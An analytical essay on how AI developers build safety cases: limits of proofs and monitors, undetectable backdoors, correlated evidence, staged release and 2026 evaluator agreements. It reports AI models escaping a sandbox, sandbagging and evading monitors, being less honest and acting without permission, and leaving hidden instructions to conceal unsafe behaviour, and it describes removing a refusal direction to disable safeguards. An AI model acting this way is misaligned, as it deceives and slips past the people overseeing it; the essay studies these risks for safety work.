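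Gross and colleagues attribute much of the loss to small errors that add up. Suppose a hundred approximations each introduce an error of at most 0.01. If the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, the total will typically be about 0.1. A proof has to allow for a total of 1, unless it can show that the errors don't all have the same sign. In the transformers, assuming the worst case for several small errors at once gave a bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. They suggest accepting a guarantee for the typical case instead of the worst case. ARC, which funded their work, aims to provide this kind of guarantee with its estimates.

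These networks lack the MLP layers that perform much of an ordinary transformer's computation. Nobody is close to proving anything comparable about a model with billions of weights.

### Writing "harmful" as a formal property

The method of Gross and colleagues can prove a bound on any property that has a formal specification. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to specify. "Gives no useful help with a weapon" is hard to specify because whether an answer helps depends on what the user already knows. Similarly, whether a change to a program is sabotage depends on what the program is for. The model's output often doesn't contain this information.

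Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to formalise events such as "the model writes buggy code". A developer could give the code to GPT-4, ask whether it contains bugs, and define the event as GPT-4 answering yes. This is a precise property of the two models together, so in principle someone could estimate its probability or prove a bound on it. But the result would be about GPT-4's answers. If GPT-4 overlooks a certain kind of bug, the model could still write many bugs of that kind despite a proof that GPT-4 never answers yes.

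ARC's plan has the same weakness. It relies on a "catastrophe detector", which might be a group of AI models that investigate each output carefully. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it, and treats this as a separate problem. A safety case based on such an estimate would need evidence that the detector recognises harm, including kinds of harm that its builders have never seen. As with probes, misuse may be the easier case, because catching a misaligned model's plans would require the detector to recognise harm that the model has tried to disguise.

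### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Cryptography limits what anyone can learn from the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways for a dishonest trainer to hide a backdoor. The first works on any model and uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. The altered model misbehaves only when the input carries a valid signature. Like Srivastava's construction, this hides the backdoor from testers who can only run the model.

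The second way also defeats an auditor who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to networks that compute a set of random features of the input and learn how to combine them. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, but tampers with the random numbers used to generate the features. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible computation can then tell the backdoored network from a clean one, so any estimate the auditor can compute from the weights will be practically the same for both. A method that accepts the clean network therefore cannot rule out harm in a deployment where the key holder chooses the inputs.

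This is a proof of concept for simple classifiers, and it requires a malicious trainer. An honest developer doesn't have to rely on the finished weights, because she sees the training process and can generate the random numbers herself. ARC's "train and explain" version depends on the same advantage. If someone deliberately selected strange weights during training, an algorithm with access to the process could record this in the explanation, even if nobody could verify it later from the weights alone. This defence is of little use to a regulator or customer who receives only the finished model, and it fails if an insider has secretly tampered with the random numbers.

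*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a further reason for optimism. Many attackers can't tamper with the weights or the random numbers, and can only add examples to the training data, with labels that show the model when to misbehave. If such an attack succeeds with m labelled examples, the training procedure has learned from them a rule that distinguishes triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

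Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a sequence of 16 numbers, and one trigger rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with a balanced accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defender's models reached 0.85 to 0.93. Neither side's models did better than chance on another rule, which depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

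However, the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and access to the weights doesn't automatically provide them. Kaneko also tried generating the examples with an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked for rules that required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but most attempts failed with ten. A defender who has never seen the bad behaviour has the same search problem as a red team.

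A scheming model might not need anyone to plant a key. In Shlegeris's example, it waits for the factors of RSA-2048, which it could recognise by multiplying them. Someone who understood the weights might notice this check, and could correctly estimate that a random string has about one chance in 10^308 of containing a given factor in a given place. That estimate would no longer hold for the model's real inputs once somebody published the factors, because the probability of the trigger appearing depends on events outside the model. In this case, the developer would need to get a description of the trigger from the weights.

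### What finite experiments can certify about a mechanism

Exact calculation is still out of reach for large models, so researchers who want to know how one works have to experiment on its internals. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. Their answer depends on D*, the information that an average experiment provides for telling the actual mechanism apart from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If D* is zero, no number of experiments can establish the claim. Otherwise, a procedure that wrongly asserts the claim with a probability of at most α, and is sure to assert it when it is true, needs on average at least

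$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

experiments. The rule of three is a special case. If a model never fails and the claim is that its failure rate is below a small number p, each test provides about p units of information. At α = 5% the formula then gives 3/p tests.

D* can be zero for behavioural tests. The researchers constructed two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that give the same outputs for the same inputs at a chosen delay. Behavioural tests at that delay cannot distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit can, with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. This is a rigorous argument for looking inside a model, although the researchers built the two networks to demonstrate it.

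The team also ran experiments on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim was that a certain small number of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) is enough to carry the answer to a simple task. To test it, the researchers replaced those heads' outputs with their outputs from a different prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed to match that prompt. They certified 220 of 223 such claims, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions for each.

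They certified a claim about misuse safeguards in the same way. In five models, 120 to 200 queries were enough to show that the model refuses fewer than 10% of harmful requests once one direction is removed from its activations. On 572 such requests, the models refused 65% to 91% before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. Anyone with the weights of these models can therefore disable the safeguard, which an ordinary refusal rate would not reveal.

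These are all claims that something exists, so one example is enough to establish each. Showing that no smaller set of heads would do takes more work, because the experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model. Showing that a model contains no mechanism for deception would likewise require ruling out every possible mechanism. Such a mechanism could involve far more than two heads, and the number of possible sets grows very quickly with their size.

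Each certificate also depends on the prompts. The researchers had complete access to the weights, but they drew the prompts at random from a set they chose. The refusal result, for instance, holds for harmful requests like those in their set. It would take a new experiment to find out whether the same direction controls refusal in a long conversation or in another language.

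## Combining several kinds of evidence in one safety case

Developers rarely base a safety case on one method. Lee and colleagues sort the evidence into seven families, including test results, studies of a model's mechanisms, expert judgement, formal proofs and data from actual use. Several partial results can together support a claim that none of them supports alone, but the strength of that claim depends on how the argument combines them.

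Sometimes each result covers a different part of the claim. A jailbreak campaign may cover misuse, while a control evaluation covers sabotage. Combining such results supports a broader claim, but that claim holds only if every part does, so confidence in it can't exceed confidence in the weakest part and may be lower. If a developer is 95% confident in each of four parts, her confidence in the whole could be as low as 80%.

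In other cases, several results support the same claim, such as that a model is not misaligned. Together they can be far stronger evidence than any one result, provided that the methods don't fail for the same reason.

### When likelihood ratios multiply

Suppose a developer has three tests, each of which passes every acceptable model and 20% of misaligned ones. One pass cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of 5. If the tests are independent, a misaligned model passes all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so three passes cut the odds by a factor of 125.

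Two tests are independent here if misaligned models that pass one are no more likely than other misaligned models to pass the second, and if the same holds among acceptable models. Tests can fail to be independent even if different teams designed them, or if one uses text and the other activations.

Now suppose that 10% of misaligned models have some property that defeats all three tests, such as an ability to recognise any test. The other 90% still pass each test independently 20% of the time. A misaligned model then passes all three with probability

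$$0.1 + 0.9\times 0.2^3 = 0.1072,$$

and the factor falls from 125 to about 9. A developer who started with a 20% suspicion of misalignment, as in Shlegeris's example, would end at 2.6% instead of 0.2%.

Each further test adds less because the misaligned models that remain are increasingly those with the property. The first pass cuts the odds by a factor of 3.6, and 36% of the misaligned models that get through have the property. The second pass cuts the odds by 2.1 and raises that share to 74%, so the third cuts them by only 1.3. In general, if a share s of misaligned models have the property and the others pass each test with probability b, passing n tests cuts the odds by a factor of

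$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)\,b^n},$$

which can never exceed 1/s.

| Tests passed | Factor if independent | Factor if 1% of misaligned models defeat every test | Factor if 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 125 | 56 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 100 | 10 |

The developer could easily overlook such a property if she measured each test separately. She would find that 28% of misaligned models pass each test, and multiplying the three rates would suggest that only about 1 in 46 passes all three. To avoid this mistake, she can run all three tests on the same model organisms and count how many pass every one.

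By the rule of three, supporting the factor of 125 would take about 375 model organisms, none of which passed all three tests. Thirty such organisms would support a factor of only 10. The organisms would also need to have the shared property at least as often as real misaligned models do, and nobody knows how often those models have it.

Even weak dependence between results reduces their value as evidence, including within one test suite. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If n prompts come in families of m, and results within a family have correlation ρ, the suite counts as roughly n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent prompts. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts of AdvBench would count as about 153.

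### Methods that could fail together

A behavioural test suite, a red-team campaign and a conversational audit can each detect a problem only if the model misbehaves during testing. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them can therefore pass all three.

Suppose that a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, and that this strategy determines everything the evaluators see. Kaur argues that no combination of their results can then carry more information about the model's alignment than the strategy itself does. This follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality, because the results depend on the model's alignment only through the strategy.

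In the three-test example, suppose that all acceptable models and 10% of misaligned ones adopt the strategy "behave well throughout". Even an evaluator who knew for certain that a model had adopted this strategy could cut the odds of misalignment only by a factor of 10. More tests of the same kind could not get her past that limit.

The limit applies only to evidence that the strategy controls. A probe might detect an intention that the model conceals, and training records might show that the developer rewarded deception before the model learned to hide it. Kaur suggests that a safety case is unsound if it claims more confidence than its combined evidence can provide, but offers no method for combining different kinds of evidence. Kaur also doubts that the idea would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative judgement.

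Other combinations have their own shared weaknesses.

| Methods | What could defeat both |
|---|---|
| Ability tests, and control evaluations in which the same model plays the attacker | The model deliberately underperforms |
| Probes and audits, both validated on model organisms | Natural flaws leave fainter traces than planted ones |
| Monitoring of a model's written reasoning, and automated grading of its transcripts | The model leaves incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning |
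| Tests on recorded traffic, and a small first release | A dangerous situation arises only in later, broader use |

In AISI's sandbagging game, neither the probes nor training on other tasks exposed the narrow flaw in the model Oak. One model isn't enough to show that the two methods' failures are correlated, but a narrow flaw could plausibly cause two quite different methods to fail together.

Alignment tests and control evaluations with human attackers are a more promising pair. If a model recognises the tests, the alignment results become less reliable, but the attackers can still show whether the safeguards hold. Even these methods could fail together, because a model capable enough to recognise the tests may also be better than the human attackers at defeating the safeguards.

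Misuse poses a different problem, because attackers look for inputs that defeat every safeguard at once. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent, together they miss one harmful request in 10,000. But that average is a poor guide to how likely an attacker is to succeed by searching for a request that gets past both.

### Making the claim smaller

A developer who can't get enough evidence for a broad claim can make a narrower one. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to a given context. The developer has some control over that context and can withhold tools, admit only certain users or limit the tasks. A model with no network access has fewer ways to do harm, and the contexts in which a narrow product is used are easier to represent in a test.

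The limits against misuse can depend on the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company trained the model to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The model can refuse these users a wider range of requests that have both harmless and harmful uses.

The developer can also test the model on recorded work. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex. If a kind of failure never occurred in that many independent tasks, the upper limit on its rate would be about one in 18,000. That limit would apply to tasks like those of OpenAI's staff, but customers' tasks may be quite different.

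Releasing a model in stages lets the developer collect evidence from real use before she expands access. If the first 10,000 uses produce no failures and she then permits another 100,000 of the same kind, she should be prepared for up to about 30 failures, by the rule of three. She can accept this risk if she can detect and repair the failures.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company restored limited access to the long-running model after pausing its internal use. It first replayed a small set of the environments where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the weeks after it restored access.

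This is good evidence for staging, since the tests alone had not revealed the problem. The replay is weaker evidence that the repair will work on new problems, because OpenAI chose environments where it already knew what had gone wrong. The model also might not repeat its original action in a replay.

Monitoring extends sampling into deployment, where the contexts are real. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI screens much of its models' activity with activation probes and sends suspicious cases to an AI reviewer. It also reviews a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass. (Its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex use skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.)

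The random sample lets OpenAI estimate how many bad runs the probes miss. If they pass 100 bad runs, the sample will contain about five, and a reviewer who recognises all five can multiply by 20 to estimate the total. But if the probes pass only one bad run, the sample has a 95% chance of missing it. A larger sample won't help if the reviewer can't recognise the misbehaviour.

### When one failure is too many

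Staged release and monitoring work well for failures that are frequent or reversible. The developer can observe some failures, measure their rate and repair the damage before giving more people access. If a single failure would be irreversible, the developer would get the decisive evidence too late to prevent the damage.

Suppose a monitor detects each failure with probability t, and the developer withdraws the model immediately after the first detection. The expected number of failures by then is 1/t, or two if the monitor catches half of them. Two failures may be acceptable in exchange for finding a flaw if each one deletes a file that a user can restore from a backup, but not if each one releases a dangerous pathogen. Even a perfect monitor would allow one release if it detected only completed releases.

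Smaller deployment stages delay the first failure but may not prevent it. If a model causes a catastrophe once in a million uses, it has a 90% chance of getting through the first 100,000 without one. The developer would then see the clean record as a reason to expand access. A scheming model could also wait until access expands before causing harm.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among its criteria for giving a risk priority. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying a model that reaches the framework's High level of capability.

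Some irreversible harms require a long series of steps, which gives a monitor time to intervene. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of the Hugging Face incident using OpenAI's new monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them). In the original incident, the agents did not breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours after that point. During a real escape in September, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

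Acting on an early alert also requires a way to stop the model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can now stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. If every route to catastrophe included a recognisable escape, OpenAI could learn from escapes without waiting for a catastrophe. Learning from escapes would not help against a model that could cause a catastrophe in one step or disguise its preparations.

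### The developers' arguments in 2026

In its safety overview of 3 September, OpenAI concluded that it could release GPT-6 Astra broadly, although the model was its first to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. In addition to its jailbreak results, OpenAI cited alignment tests and the simulation with Codex tasks to support its claim that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also added monitoring for misalignment whenever customers use the model with tools.

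The overview describes a weakness in the monitoring. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these findings came largely from tests in which testers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated restrictions less often overall. OpenAI also acknowledges in the system card that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment tests show about behaviour outside the tests.

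These weaknesses make it harder to treat the results as independent. Fewer flags in the simulation could mean that Astra misbehaved less, or that it left less evidence of misbehaviour. In the second case, the monitor could also miss misbehaviour after release. OpenAI's evidence for an improvement is broader than a single test score, but it does not justify multiplying the strengths of the individual results together.

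Most of the overview's claims also compare Astra with Sol. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often argue a system is no worse than an existing one, even though nobody formally certified the existing one as safe. If Sol's risk was too high, Astra's might be too high even if it were half as large.

A few weeks later, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without permission (quoted in thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Behavioural tests were enough to stop this release because a developer can reject a safety case over one serious failure.

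On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases about reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, such a case should rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds at which training must stop. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each case, each with the power to veto the run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

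The guidelines contain no conclusion about whether any particular model is safe. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment, so a successful case would show only that OpenAI could train a model safely.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, extends the approach to deployment. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. During training, when a model's alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring. Alignment and controls on the whole system matter more as the model gains access to the outside world.

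OpenAI says that several layers of protection reduce its dependence on any one of them. The September escape supports this, because a network fault defeated the containment but not the monitoring. It is less clear that the layers within the monitoring system fail independently. An AI reviewer examines the model's reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent looks at the cases the reviewer flags. If the model hides its purpose from the reviewer, the investigator may never see the case.

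Anthropic's 2026 risk reports combine evidence from behavioural audits, interpretability, exercises with model organisms and monitoring in deployment. In September the company rated catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low", though it admits that evaluation awareness is a weak point.

Interpretability and monitoring complement the audits because they don't depend entirely on how a model behaves in a test. But in its February report, Anthropic based its claim about dangerous goals on an alignment assessment, and it used interpretability partly to justify trusting that assessment. If interpretability misses the way a model manipulates the assessment, both parts of the argument fail, so Anthropic cannot count them as independent reasons for confidence.

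### What outside evaluators need

An outsider who tests only the finished model can't see how the developer arrived at it. Suppose a training process always produces misaligned models, and each has the 10.7% chance of passing all three tests from the earlier example. If the developer makes ten models independently and releases the first that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 68%. Passing all three tests then cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of only 1.5, but an evaluator who doesn't know about the discarded models would think it cuts them by a factor of 9.

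Apollo Research argues that tests of the final model will be insufficient to assess scheming. It wants third parties to conduct "training-run assessments" or to verify the developer's own safety claims. An assessment could cover earlier versions of the model, transcripts from training, the training tasks and the rewards. It could also cover how the developer responded to warning signs, which would reveal whether the developer kept retraining the model until it passed the tests.

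Training records may also contain evidence of problems that the final model conceals. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had begun to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

To judge a combined safety case, evaluators would also need the results of every method on the same reference models, because separate detection rates can't show whether two methods miss the same flaws. If the developer withholds these joint results or never collected them, evaluators have no basis for multiplying the methods' likelihood ratios.

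In the autumn of 2026, developers began to give outsiders more access. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (an outside body that works within the company) and promised it access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. In October, Anthropic also gave employee-level access to METR, a non-profit evaluator, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

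OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training.
- Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

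Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims the team will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The evidence for the third claim depends partly on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence if OpenAI couldn't have detected the reasoning behind an attempt.

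The terms give Apollo access to training data, earlier model versions and reward records, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. thezvi welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised.

Control over publication is also disputed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval of full reports but would redact confidential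 information.

Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, and the questions it couldn't assess, in two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Where supporting evidence is left out, readers will have to rely on Apollo's judgement. The reports hadn't come out when OpenAI announced the four agreements, so there were no findings yet on whether this access reveals problems that tests of finished models miss.
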